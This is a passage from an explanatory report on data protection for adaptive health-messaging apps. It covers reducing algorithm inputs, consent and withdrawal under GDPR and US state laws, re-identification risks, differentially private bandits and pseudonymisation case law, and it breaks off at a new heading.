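For the fifth step, the team used 5,199 records from 1,181 people who used the app during the COVID-19 pandemic to estimate how likely a person in a given state was to complete each type of challenge. The state combined how many challenges of each type the person had completed (0 to 4, for four types), whether they had completed one the day before, and one of four levels of mood or tiredness. That makes 5⁴ × 2 × 4 = 5,000 possible states. A completed challenge earned a reward of 1 − *C*/5, where *C* is the number of that type the person had already completed. The first distraction challenge earned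 1 and the fifth 0.2, which steered the algorithm towards variety.

The team then computed the best policy for each set of inputs and ran it for 28 days on 1,000 simulated adolescents.

| Inputs the policy used | Completed, simulation with mood | Gain over random | Completed, simulation with tiredness | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 52.8% | – | 52.7% | – |
| Counts of each challenge type | 50.1% | −5.1% | 51.8% | −1.7% |
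| Yesterday's completion | 55.7% | 5.5% | 55.5% | 5.3% |
| Mood or tiredness | 54.8% | 3.8% | 54.7% | 3.8% |
| All inputs, looking only at today | 56.8% | 7.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| All inputs, planning ahead | 57.9% | 9.7% | 58.7% | 11.4% |

The gains look larger than they are because they are relative. In the mood simulation, random choice led to 14.8 completed challenges out of 28. Using the previous day's completion, which the app records without asking any questions, raised this to 15.6. Using all the inputs and planning ahead raised it to 16.2, a further 0.6 of a challenge in four weeks. It is unclear how much of that further gain came from mood, because the full model also counted challenge types and the team reports no version that leaves out only mood. The previous day's completion also produced most of the gain in variety. It brought people 16% further than random choice towards completing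 four challenges of each type, compared with 18% for the full model.

### What the simulations leave open

The results for tiredness (11.4%) and mood (9.7%) are not directly comparable because they come from different simulated populations. In one simulation, the chance of completing a challenge depended on mood, which changed from day to day as it had in the records. In the other, tiredness replaced mood. The adolescents in the mood simulation had no tiredness level, so the team could not run both policies on the same people. They compared each policy only with random choice in its own simulation, and concluded that the two inputs perform about equally well. That is enough for their purpose, because tiredness is less sensitive information and only has to match mood to replace it.

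We can be less certain that either policy would work on real adolescents. The team tested each policy on the same estimated probabilities they had used to compute it. If distraction looked unusually good for tired people in the records by chance, the policy would choose it for them and this would count as a success in the simulation. The confidence intervals, roughly one percentage point either way, reflect only chance variation among the simulated adolescents. Simulating more of them would narrow the intervals but add no information about real adolescents.

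The records have weaknesses too. All participants received the challenges in the same order, so a type of challenge may look unpopular only because it came late, when people were losing interest. The people in the analysis were also probably keener than most participants. They completed about 53% of challenges under simulated random choice, compared with about 30% in the full dataset. A trial that gave some participants the version with mood and others the version without it would be a much better test.

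ReDS is also partly circular, since the team needed mood data from an earlier study to show that Grow It! can do without mood data. A company with no such records could rely on published research, or ask a small group of volunteers for the data and drop the input for everyone else if it adds little.

Sometimes the developers can keep an input but make it less precise. The walking app needs only the user's town to check the weather, so the phone can discard the exact coordinates before it sends anything. The UK data protection regulator's draft *Guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services* (Information Commissioner's Office, 2025) recommends that makers consider how precise a location each feature needs.

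### Permission under the GDPR

The GDPR requires a company to state specific purposes before it collects personal data, and bars it from later using the data for incompatible purposes. "Choosing which walking prompt to send you, and when" is specific enough to show that the app doesn't need the user's contacts, while "improving our services" is too vague to judge whether any input is needed. Pooled learning is a separate purpose, because it uses one person's responses to choose messages for other people.

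The GDPR requires each purpose to have one of six legal bases. The walking company can realistically choose among its contract with the user, its legitimate interests and consent. A contract covers only what the company needs to deliver the service the user asked for. If that service is adaptive prompts, the contract covers the use of steps and past responses, but probably not pooled learning, which mostly benefits others. To rely on legitimate interests, the company must weigh its aim against the user's interests and allow users to object.

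The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and a legal basis is required as well. Neither a contract nor a legitimate interest is among the exceptions.

| | Consumer walking app | Diabetes app | University trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely legal basis | Contract for the prompts; legitimate interests or consent for pooled learning | The clinic's public task or its contract with the patient, depending on the country | Public task |
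| Likely exception for health data | Explicit consent | Healthcare by people with a duty of secrecy | Scientific research under EU or national law |

The diabetes company can handle patients' data on the clinic's behalf under the healthcare exception. If it also uses the data to improve the product it sells to other clinics, it is acting for itself and will probably need the patients' explicit consent. In the university trial, research ethics requires participants to sign a consent form even if the university's legal basis for using their data is its public task.

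A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, governs reading information from someone's phone or watch. It requires consent, even for information unrelated to health, unless reading the information is strictly necessary for a service the user requested.

If the planned use is likely to create a high risk to people, the company must also write a data protection impact assessment before it starts. The GDPR lists large-scale use of health data as one of the cases that require an assessment. The assessment describes what the company will do, explains why this is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. According to the ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026), most makers of connected consumer devices will have to write one. A team that has worked through ReDS already has much of the justification for each input.

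### When steps, location and mood become health data

The GDPR defines health data as personal data related to a person's physical or mental health "which reveal information about his or her health status". A step count may reveal a lot about someone's health or nothing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted the rules on sensitive data broadly in two cases that did not involve apps.

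The CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, concerned the head of a Lithuanian organisation that received EU money, who had not filed a declaration of private interests. A public commission would have put parts of the declaration online. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that the form did not ask about sexual orientation, but a reader could deduce it from the name of the person's partner. The Court ruled that the prohibition on processing special category data extends to data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information", as quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*.

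The CJEU's *ND v DR* (2024), case C-21/23, concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. Customers entered a name, an address and details of the product, and a rival pharmacist sued, arguing that the seller needed customers' consent to use their health data. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR*, the Court agreed that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data because they allow conclusions about a person's health. This applies even though a customer might be buying for someone else. The Court also held that national law may allow competitors to sue over such breaches, so an app maker has to expect challenges from rivals as well as regulators.

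By this reasoning, almost everything the diabetes app stores about an identified user is health data, including the step count, because only people with diabetes receive the app. The same is true of the university trial's data. The walking app's data is harder to classify because anyone can download the app.

One difficulty is that the ICO gives a company's intention more weight than the CJEU does. In a 2023 ruling on Meta, the CJEU held that the prohibition applies even if a company does not want to learn anything sensitive, and even if its conclusion is wrong. The ICO's final guidance of June 2026 covers cases where a company intends "to infer or guess" sensitive details, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *ICO guidance on the Internet of Things* (2026) reports. The ICO considers a step count alone unlikely to be health data, because a low count may only mean that the user left the tracker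 at home or went cycling. The count becomes health data when a company turns it into a wellness score, or when an insurer uses it to set a premium.

| Data in the walking app | Probably ordinary personal data | Probably health data |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The app compares today's count with the user's average | The app estimates fitness or illness from the count |
| Location | The user's town, for the weather | Weekly visits to a dialysis clinic |
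| Mood | One tap on how the day went, used for that day's message | A log that the app checks for signs of depression |

The ICO's 2025 draft says without qualification that location data is not special category data. That is right for location as a type of data, but anyone who sees a record of a person's weekly clinic visits can conclude that the person probably has kidney disease. Under the CJEU's approach, that record is health data.

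A safeguard can also require an operator to process health data. De Groot and colleagues suggest that Grow It! should offer help to adolescents who are extremely tired all the time. To do this, the operator has to look for people whose tiredness suggests illness, which means processing health data. The safeguard is still worth having, so the operator should ask for explicit consent from the start. The walking company would be wise to do the same in the EU if its records might reveal users' health.

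### Consent to an algorithm that will change

Consent is valid only if people give it freely, for specific purposes, knowing what they are agreeing to, and through a clear action such as ticking an empty box. Explicit consent also needs a clear written or spoken statement. The ICO's *How do we ensure our IoT products process information lawfully?* gives the example of a smartwatch that sends the user to a phone app, where the maker asks for explicit consent to use heart rate data for fitness tracking.

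People consent to the use of certain kinds of data for certain purposes, rather than to the odds of receiving a particular message. If users of the walking app have agreed that it may use their steps, the weather and their responses to learn which prompts get them walking, the nightly updates stay within that consent. The developers therefore don't need to tell a new user what the algorithm will have learned in six months, which they cannot know in advance.

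The company should ask users for permission again if it adds heart rate to the data it collects or wants to share the data with an insurer. It is less clear whether a change in the algorithm's reward requires new permission. If the algorithm switches from increasing steps to increasing time spent in the app, it uses the same data for a goal that users never agreed to. The cautious choice is to treat this as a new purpose.

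An algorithm with many inputs can also make sensitive inferences that nobody planned. Suppose it learns that people who use their phone at 3 a.m. respond better to gentle messages. It then treats those users differently because of a pattern that may reveal insomnia or depression, even though nobody has labelled them as having either. No consent form can list such discoveries in advance, which is another reason to limit the inputs.

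The GDPR gives researchers more latitude. Its preamble lets participants consent to an area of research, because scientists often cannot state every purpose when they collect data. The university could use this for later studies of walking prompts, but a company that just wants to improve its product probably could not.

Companies can also undermine consent by asking for it badly. The ICO describes a smartwatch owner who has reached step 12 of a 20-step set-up full of privacy choices and is unlikely to be considering any of them properly. In a better version, the watch requests location access when the owner first opens the activity log, with the switch off by default. The ICO also forbids repeated requests in quick succession and labels that make people feel guilty, such as "No, I prefer a worse experience". A company that already uses a bandit should keep consent requests outside the bandit's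 control, because a bandit that chose their wording and counted each "yes" as a reward could learn to use the labels that the ICO forbids.

### What refusal and withdrawal do to a learning system

The ICO requires separate choices for separate purposes, called granular consent. A user of the walking app might share steps but not location, or accept personal prompts but refuse pooled learning. The company may not make consent a condition of the service unless the service needs the data. Where the data is necessary, consent is usually the wrong legal basis. The ICO gives the example of a GPS tracker for children, which cannot work without location data, so a contract is the better basis. If the necessary data is health data, the company still needs an exception such as explicit consent.

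Every optional input will be missing from some users' records. Developers can fit a simpler model for people who withhold location, or treat "not shared" as a separate value. Either way, these users will probably receive messages that are timed less well, and the company should tell them so without exaggerating. It may stop matching their prompts to the weather, but it may not punish them by removing unrelated features. The pooled model is also trained only on data from people who share, so if people with a stigmatised illness refuse more often, the messages may suit them less well.

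Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. When a person withdraws consent, the company must stop using their data. If the person asks, the company must also delete the data, unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. What the company did with the data before the withdrawal remains lawful.

Deleting one person's data can change which messages other users receive. Suppose a pooled Thompson sampling model has one response from each of twenty people. Eight of the ten who received message A walked afterwards, as did five of the ten who received message B. With a flat prior, the distributions are Beta(9,3) for A and Beta(6,6) for B, so the app sends B about 9% of the time. If someone who walked after message A withdraws, the company subtracts her success. A's distribution becomes Beta(8,3), and B's share of the messages sent to other users rises to about 12%.

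The company can remove her contribution exactly because this bandit stores simple counts, provided that it also kept a record of who contributed what. If it used a large model that blends everyone's data into thousands of parameters, it would usually have to retrain the model without her data or settle for an approximation. Even after exact subtraction, her data still has an indirect effect, because her response led the app to send message A slightly more often while it was in the system, and the app still holds other people's responses to those extra messages.

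Whether the company must also correct the model depends on whether the model contains personal data. In 2024, the EU's data protection authorities said that developers cannot assume a trained model is anonymous. Before a company promises on the consent screen to delete all of a person's data, it should find out whether it can remove that data from its model.

### American state laws and the UK guidance

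Washington's My Health My Data Act lets the walking company collect health data from its Seattle users if they consent. Without consent, it can collect only the data it needs to provide a service the user requested. That exception could cover data used for the user's own prompts, but learning from users' pooled data would probably need consent. The company needs separate consent to share the data and a signed authorisation, which expires after a year, to sell it.

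Washington also bans anyone from setting up a virtual boundary around a place that provides in-person healthcare in order to track people seeking care, collect their health data, or send them messages about their health. LowSalt4Life 2 reacts when someone enters a restaurant or grocery shop, which the ban does not cover. An app that sent a stress prompt whenever someone arrived at a clinic might break the law even if that person had asked for the prompts, because the ban has no exception for consent.

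Nevada has a similar law but defines health data more narrowly, as data that a company uses to identify someone's health status. Maryland's general privacy law uses a similar definition but has a stricter necessity requirement. Even with a person's consent, a company may collect or use their health data only if this is strictly necessary for a product or service they requested.

| | When a step count is health data | What the company needs | Who can enforce the rules |
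|---|---|---|---|
| EU | When it allows conclusions about health, whatever the company's aim | A legal basis and an exception, usually explicit consent for a consumer app | Regulators, users and, in some countries, competitors |
| UK | Mainly when the company intends to infer health from it | A legal basis and an exception | The ICO and users |
| Washington | When it identifies health status, including status that an algorithm derives | Consent, or necessity for a requested service | The attorney general and users |
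| Nevada | When the company uses it to identify health status | Consent, or necessity for a requested service | The attorney general |
| Maryland | When the company uses it to identify health status | Strict necessity for a requested service | The attorney general |

Like Maryland's law, the UK guidance limits collection to what is strictly necessary, and like EU law, it requires a clear opt-in wherever a company relies on consent. It covers screens and settings in far more detail than either. Its scope is odd for health apps, though, because the ICO's *About this guidance* includes fitness trackers and smartwatches but excludes mobile phones. The developer of a walking app that reads steps from a watch therefore has detailed guidance to follow, but must rely on the general law for a version that uses only the phone's pedometer.

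### The Digital Omnibus on data

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed definition, information would not be personal data for a company just because someone else could identify the person. If the walking company replaced names with codes and sent its logs to an analytics firm, the firm could more easily argue that the GDPR did not apply to it. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that EU data protection authorities objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

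The member states announced their position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition and added rules on pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi had welcomed the removal of the new definition from an earlier draft, but Business Federations from the D9+ countries (2026) said dropping it would undermine one of the reform's main aims. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticised the Council's approach in June for leaving too much to the regulators whose strict interpretations had prompted the reform.

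Privacy campaigners now object mainly to a new legal article on AI. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that companies could use personal data for almost anything "in the context of AI", because the law would presume they had a legitimate interest. The group calls this expropriation. Rudl (2026) describes the change more cautiously in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writing that companies would still rely on the GDPR's existing ground of legitimate interests and that people would keep a right to object.

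On either reading, the walking company could more easily run pooled learning without asking for consent. A legitimate interest would still not be enough for health data, because the separate prohibition would remain. But White reports that the Council also wants to allow sensitive data to be used in AI training, with new safeguards, which may weaken that prohibition too.

The Council and the European Parliament cannot begin negotiations until the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* on the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. noyb writes that Germany supported the Council's text, but Rudl reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. For now, the GDPR applies unchanged.

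### Whether users or developers should decide

Granular consent reflects the view that informed users should decide how much privacy to give up for better messages. People differ in what they regard as private. A developer who removes a nightly question about mood makes that decision for users with depression, some of whom may be willing to answer it so that messages arrive when they can help.

De Groot and colleagues value this choice but doubt that users can always make it well. They review research on the privacy paradox, the finding that people who worry about privacy often share their data anyway. Some do so because others do, some because they trust the company, and some because they are tired of privacy decisions. People also tend to underestimate the risks of things they like, which may include an app they have just chosen to download. The team concludes that developers owe users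 a duty of care and should look for less risky inputs before asking users to share data.

The privacy paradox supports this conclusion less strongly than it seems to. A person who shares their location despite disliking it may have decided that the benefit is worth it, and an outsider cannot easily tell that decision from a mistake. Developers also misjudge risks, and their employers often gain from collecting more data. The Grow It! team ranked tiredness as less sensitive than mood based on earlier research, including a study of what university students were willing to disclose, but describes no consultation with the app's own users.

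A better argument for the duty of care is that users cannot judge the benefit. No adolescent using Grow It! could have known that the full model would add about 0.6 of a challenge in four weeks, because estimating that requires the records of many users. When a consent screen offers "better suggestions" in return for mood data, users therefore have to weigh a risk they can partly imagine against a benefit they cannot estimate. The developers should measure the benefit first, drop inputs that add little, and tell users roughly how much each remaining input helps, so that users can make an informed choice about sharing it.

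Children need additional protection. Grow It! was open to people from the age of 12, and in the UK a company that relies on consent needs a parent's authorisation for anyone under 13.

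## Protecting the data during learning and sharing

A user who has agreed to share step counts with the walking app still relies on the company to keep them from everyone else. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk and gives encryption and pseudonymisation as examples, but leaves the choice of method to the company. An adaptive algorithm can reveal data as it learns and sends messages, so securing the database isn't enough.

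| Where data can leak | How it happens | A first defence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | A hacker, an employee or a careless export exposes stored records | Encrypt the records, and delete raw readings once the phone has worked out the context |
| The pooled model | One person's responses change the messages that other people receive | Limit how far one person can change the model |
| The messages | A partner or colleague reads the lock screen | Use neutral wording, and show details only after the user unlocks the phone |
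| Transfers | An analytics or advertising company receives data it can link to a person | Send less data to fewer recipients |

The pooled model can leak personal information when few people share a context. If only one user of the walking app is awake at 3 a.m., the app's odds for that hour depend entirely on her responses. Anyone else who later opens the app at 3 a.m. receives messages that reflect her responses.

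Messages can themselves reveal private information, which is easy to overlook because they are the product. Anyone who sees "Your glucose is high, time for a walk" on a phone can infer that its owner probably has diabetes, whereas "Time for a walk?" does not reveal this. Timing can reveal as much as wording. If an app sends breathing exercises only when it estimates that someone is stressed, anyone who sees one can infer the estimate. Exploration makes this inference less certain. Suppose a person is stressed a fifth of the time, and the app sends the exercise on 80% of stressed occasions and 20% of calm ones. An onlooker who sees the exercise can then infer only a 50% chance that the person is stressed.

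### How little data identifies a person

Removing names from sensor data protects people less than it seems to. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) tested a public dataset of 75 days of movements by 100,000 people in Japan. Its publisher had replaced coordinates with squares on an unnamed grid and dates with day numbers.

The team first worked out where and when the data were collected. They compared the density of people on the grid with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, and Nagoya matched almost perfectly. Five unusual days off matched the country's public holidays only if the records began on 15 September 2019. With that start date, the quietest day in residential areas was 12 October, when Typhoon Hagibis struck.

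They then measured how much an attacker would need to know about someone to single out that person's record.

| What the attacker knows | Share of people singled out |
|---|---|
| One place and time | 13% |
| Two places and times | 97% |
| Home and workplace | 68% |
| Home, workplace and one other frequent place | 91% |

The team chose not to name anyone, and these figures describe uniqueness among the 100,000 people in the dataset, not among everyone in Nagoya. To identify someone, an attacker must also know that the person is in the dataset. A colleague who has seen the walking app on someone's phone knows this, and probably also knows where that person lives and works.

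Adding random noise to each location did not solve the problem. With noise on the scale of a kilometre, the data could still be traced to Nagoya, and repeated visits to the same place helped reveal where people lived. Stronger noise made the data useless for studying how people move.

An app that needs only the type of place can avoid storing users' movements. *From Coordinates to Context* (2025) examines phone data for recognising stress. With raw GPS data, a simulated attacker could narrow a record down to about five candidates with over 80% accuracy. One method of encoding the locations cut the rate of exact matches to between a third and a half of that for raw GPS. LowSalt4Life 2 could store "restaurant" rather than the address.

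Body signals can also identify people. In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) matched heart traces to individuals with 85% accuracy. Their model wrongly matched 15.6% of the people it should have rejected as strangers. These results probably overstate the danger for the walking app, because the study covered only about a hundred people, most of them heart patients, and used full electrical recordings. Picking one person out of a million from a smartwatch's pulse readings is much harder.

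### What differential privacy promises

Removing identifiers protects privacy only if the company correctly guesses what an attacker already knows. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a system's output can depend on one person's data, and that limit holds whatever else the attacker has found out.

Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's record. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs *S*,

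P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The number δ is the tiny probability that the limit may fail. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, one person's record can make any output at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that someone's record is in the data can therefore become at most about 62% sure.

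The usual way to meet the limit is to add noise. Suppose the walking app counts every evening how many people in a group walked after message A. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the software adds a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution is symmetrical, with a sharp peak at zero. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is √2 × 2, or about 2.8 people.

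The noise is the same size in every group, so it distorts the success rate far more in a small group. The table compares the noise with ordinary chance variation, assuming a true success rate of 50%.

| Group size | Chance variation | Privacy noise | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 11 percentage points | 14 points | 18 points |
| 800 people | 1.8 points | 0.35 points | 1.8 points |

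The noise added for privacy barely affects the estimated rate in the group of 800, but in the group of 20 it is larger than the chance variation that already made the rate hard to estimate. Strong privacy protection therefore makes it harder to find out whether the app works for a small minority.

Repeated releases also weaken privacy protection. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for tracking privacy loss, the budgets of separate releases add together. If the company releases a new count every day for 180 days at ε = 0.5, a person who contributes every day has a total ε of 90. The limit on the change in probability is then e^90, a 40-digit number, which provides no protection. Tighter accounting reduces the total to about 55 if δ is one in 100,000, but that limit is still too loose to be meaningful. A company that advertises "ε = 0.5" should therefore say whether the figure covers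 one response, one day, or everything a person ever contributes.

### Why a bandit needs the joint form

The forms of differential privacy differ in whom the user has to trust. In the central form, a trusted server holds the raw data and adds noise to what it releases. In the local form, each phone adds noise before it sends anything, so users don't have to trust the server, but the results are less accurate. If 800 phones each add Laplace noise with ε = 0.5 to their own yes or no, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 80 people. This is 10 percentage points of the success rate, compared with 0.35 when the server adds the noise once.

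Neither form is suitable for the messages themselves, because a useful message has to depend on the recipient's context. Suppose a breathing exercise helps when the user is stressed and a walk helps when they are calm. If the choice of message had to satisfy differential privacy at ε = 0.5, switching the user's state from calm to stressed could make the breathing exercise at most 1.65 times as likely. The app could then choose the right message at most 62% of the time, averaged over the two states, however much it had learned.

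Shariff and Sheffet (2018), in *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits*, proved the general result in terms of regret, the reward an algorithm loses compared with always choosing the best action. For any ε below ln 2 (about 0.69) and δ below 0.25, a contextual bandit that satisfies the standard definition of differential privacy has regret that grows in proportion to the number of decision points, so it keeps making mistakes at a substantial rate however long it runs.

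They used joint differential privacy instead. The message a user receives may depend fully on that user's own context, but the messages everyone else receives may depend on it only slightly. Let *D* and *D′* differ only in the context and reward at decision point *t*, and let *a*₋ₜ stand for all the messages except the one sent at *t*. Then, for every set of outcomes *E*,

P[*a*₋ₜ ∈ *E* | *D*] ≤ e^ε · P[*a*₋ₜ ∈ *E* | *D′*] + δ.

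This definition protects a user even if all the other users compare their messages to work out her data. It doesn't protect the message on her own lock screen, so the company still needs neutral wording.

It also treats each decision point as a separate person, which suits a shop with one-time visitors better than a health app, whose users return every day. Protection weakens roughly in proportion to the number of responses a person contributes, so 180 responses at ε = 0.5 again give a total ε of about 90.

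### Adding noise to the running sums

Shariff and Sheffet's algorithm is a linear bandit. It represents each possible message and its context as a list of *d* numbers, *x*, which might include the hour, the steps so far and the type of message. It assumes the expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers and tries to learn the weights.

The algorithm needs only two running sums to estimate its weights. After each decision point, it adds *xx*ᵀ, a table of every product of two numbers in *x*, to a matrix *G*. It also adds *x* multiplied by the reward *y* to a vector *u*. The estimated weights are then roughly *G*⁻¹*u*, as in ordinary linear regression. The algorithm sends the message with the highest plausible reward, which is its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty.

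The private version adds noise to both sums but otherwise discards no information. It learns from past users only through these noisy sums, so its later choices cannot reveal more about them than the sums do. The current user's context is the only input used without added noise.

A running sum is harder to protect because a response from day 1 remains in every later total. If the software added fresh noise to a simple daily count for 180 days and kept the privacy budget for each response at 0.5, each day could use only 0.5/180, and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 509 people.

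The tree-based method that Shariff and Sheffet adopted needs much less noise. The software keeps separate noisy sums for single days, pairs of days, blocks of four days, and so on up to 128. To find the total for the first 100 days, it adds the sums for a block of 64 days, a block of 32 and a block of 4. Each response falls into at most eight blocks rather than 180 totals, so each block can use a privacy budget of 0.5/8. No total needs more than seven blocks, so the standard deviation of its noise stays below about 60.

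The bandit does the same with matrices, using Gaussian or similar noise. Because the noise makes the estimates less certain, the algorithm must also increase its uncertainty bonus, which makes it explore more.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a linear bandit without privacy has regret of about *d*√*n* after *n* decision points. Privacy adds about *d*^(3/4)·√(*n*/ε), so cutting ε to a quarter doubles the added regret. Both terms grow with √*n*, so the average loss per message shrinks as data accumulate, but privacy accounts for a substantial part of that loss however long the app runs.

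### Sharing encoded feedback

*Privacy-Preserving Bandits* (Malekzadeh, Athanasakis and colleagues, 2019) presents a system in which the server never receives the raw context. Each phone runs its own bandit, called a local agent, and shares feedback in the following steps.

1. After a number of interactions, the phone decides at random, with probability *p*, whether to share one of them.
2. It replaces the detailed context with a code that stands for a cluster of similar contexts, and sends the code, the action and the reward.
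3. An intermediary called a shuffler, which runs on secure hardware, strips out details such as the internet address and mixes reports from many phones.
4. The shuffler discards any code that too few phones have reported.
5. The server updates a shared model with the remaining reports, and new users' phones start from that model.

The system adds no noise to the reports. Its protection comes from random participation and from each report having many identical companions. When the codes work as intended, the budget is

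ε = ln[*p*(2 − *p*)/(1 − *p*) + 1 − *p*].

At *p* = 0.5 this gives ln 2, or about 0.693. The guarantee also includes a δ, which shrinks quickly as more users share each code, so an app with few users gets weaker protection.

The private system was 2.6% less accurate than a version that shared raw contexts when the agents categorised videos, and 3.6% less accurate when they categorised texts. On advertising data, the private system did slightly better, perhaps because fewer distinct contexts made learning faster. In simulations, agents that started from a shared model were more than twice as effective as agents that learned alone, even with relatively few users.

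None of the tests used health data. Feedback on health messages is much noisier than a video's category, which is fixed, because a person may ignore a good prompt when the phone is in another room. Each user also shared only one interaction. Malekzadeh and colleagues state that *m* reports from one person raise the privacy budget to *m*ε, which would be about 125 for a person who reported once a day for 180 days.

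The threshold protects people in unusual situations by discarding their reports, so the shared model learns nothing from them. A night-shift worker would have good privacy but would receive messages designed around people who work during the day.

### Private bandits since 2025

Recent theoretical research has greatly reduced the regret that privacy adds, at least when users can trust the server. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Sarmasarkar, 2026) extended joint privacy to models that suit yes-or-no rewards, such as whether a person walked. These models have no simple formula based on running sums, so the algorithm has to protect each step of a longer calculation. The added regret still grows with √*n*.

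Saha, Abernethy and colleagues (2026) removed that growth for linear bandits in *Adversarial Contextual Bandits via Private Online Confidence Oracles*. Shariff and Sheffet's method adds enough noise for the worst case in every direction of the data. The new method measures how uncertain the model is in each direction and adjusts the noise to match. Its added regret is about *d*²/ε, apart from factors that grow very slowly with time. Earlier work had achieved something similar only by assuming that contexts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, an assumption that seasons and changing habits would violate.

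The table applies the formulas to *d* = 5 and ε = 0.5. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows how the losses grow but not how large they would be in a real app.

| Decision points | Regret from learning | Added by Shariff and Sheffet's method | Added by Saha and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 473 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 4,729 | 50 |

Learning takes more data when users don't trust the server and their phones must add noise to the data before sending it. *Locally Private Nonparametric Contextual Multi-armed Bandits with Transfer Learning* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of privacy for bandits that make few assumptions about how context affects reward, and shows that extra context variables slow private learning more than ordinary learning. With four variables and a moderate gap between the best message and the next best (β = 1 in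 the paper's notation), halving the average loss takes about 8 times as much data without privacy and 32 times as much with it. Dropping an unnecessary input is therefore even more valuable when phones add the noise.

No deployed health-messaging system is publicly known to use a differentially private bandit. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) lists HeartSteps, which encourages physical activity, and Oralytics, which supports oral care, as deployed programmes, and notes that recent personalised programmes use Thompson sampling. The small size of health trials is a good reason for caution about adding the noise that differential privacy requires. DIAMANTE analysed 168 people across three arms, and noise that would be negligible among a million users could hide the whole effect in a trial of that size. That reason does not apply to a commercial app with a million users,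 although the app would still need a privacy budget that covers each person's full history rather than one response.

### Keeping data on the phone

A company can also reduce the risk by collecting less data centrally.

| Approach | What the company receives | Help for new users | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device learning | Nothing about contexts or responses | None | Data on a lost or hacked phone |
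| Federated learning | Updates to a shared model | A shared starting model | Details inside an update, and the shared model |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Only the sum of many updates | A shared starting model | The shared model |
| Coded logs on a server | Every context and response, under a code | A shared starting model | Everything, if someone links a code to a person |

On-device learning is the simplest choice when an app has few messages and sends them often. The walking app's two-message bandit needs to store only four counts, which any phone can do. However, on-device learning starts slowly for each new user.

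In federated learning, each phone trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. With a linear bandit, these changes can reveal the data. After a single decision point, the phone's update to the running sum is the table *xx*ᵀ, and anyone who has that table can calculate the context *x*, apart from its sign. Companies often say that data never leave the phone in federated learning, which can be misleading in this case.

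Secure aggregation encrypts the updates so that the server can read only their sum across many phones. The shared model may still depend noticeably on one unusual person's data, so it also needs differential privacy. Malekzadeh and colleagues add that federated learning is harder to coordinate than their own system and requires more processing on the phone, which matters for users with older devices.

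### Coded data and the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*

Most companies use a simpler method, pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, and they store the key that links the two separately. This limits the damage if someone steals the logs without the key. The legal effect of pseudonymisation depends on who holds the data.

The leading case began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB passed some of the comments, with codes in place of names, to the consultancy Deloitte without telling people that it would. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them.

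The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release on the ruling, sets out two conclusions that matter for health apps. Coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the duty to inform people depends on the position of the organisation that collects the data, at the time of collection. The agency in this case therefore had to tell people about the transfer to Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

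The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. If the walking company sends coded step counts to an analytics firm, the data remain personal for the company, which holds the key and must tell users about the firm. The data might not be personal for the firm if it has no realistic way to identify anyone. The firm would find this hard to argue if the logs contained locations, since two places and times singled out 97% of people in the Japanese data.

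Detailed guidance is still incomplete. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) on 7 July. Under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). In February, the board was still working on separate guidelines on pseudonymisation, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026).

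### Deleting a person from a trained model

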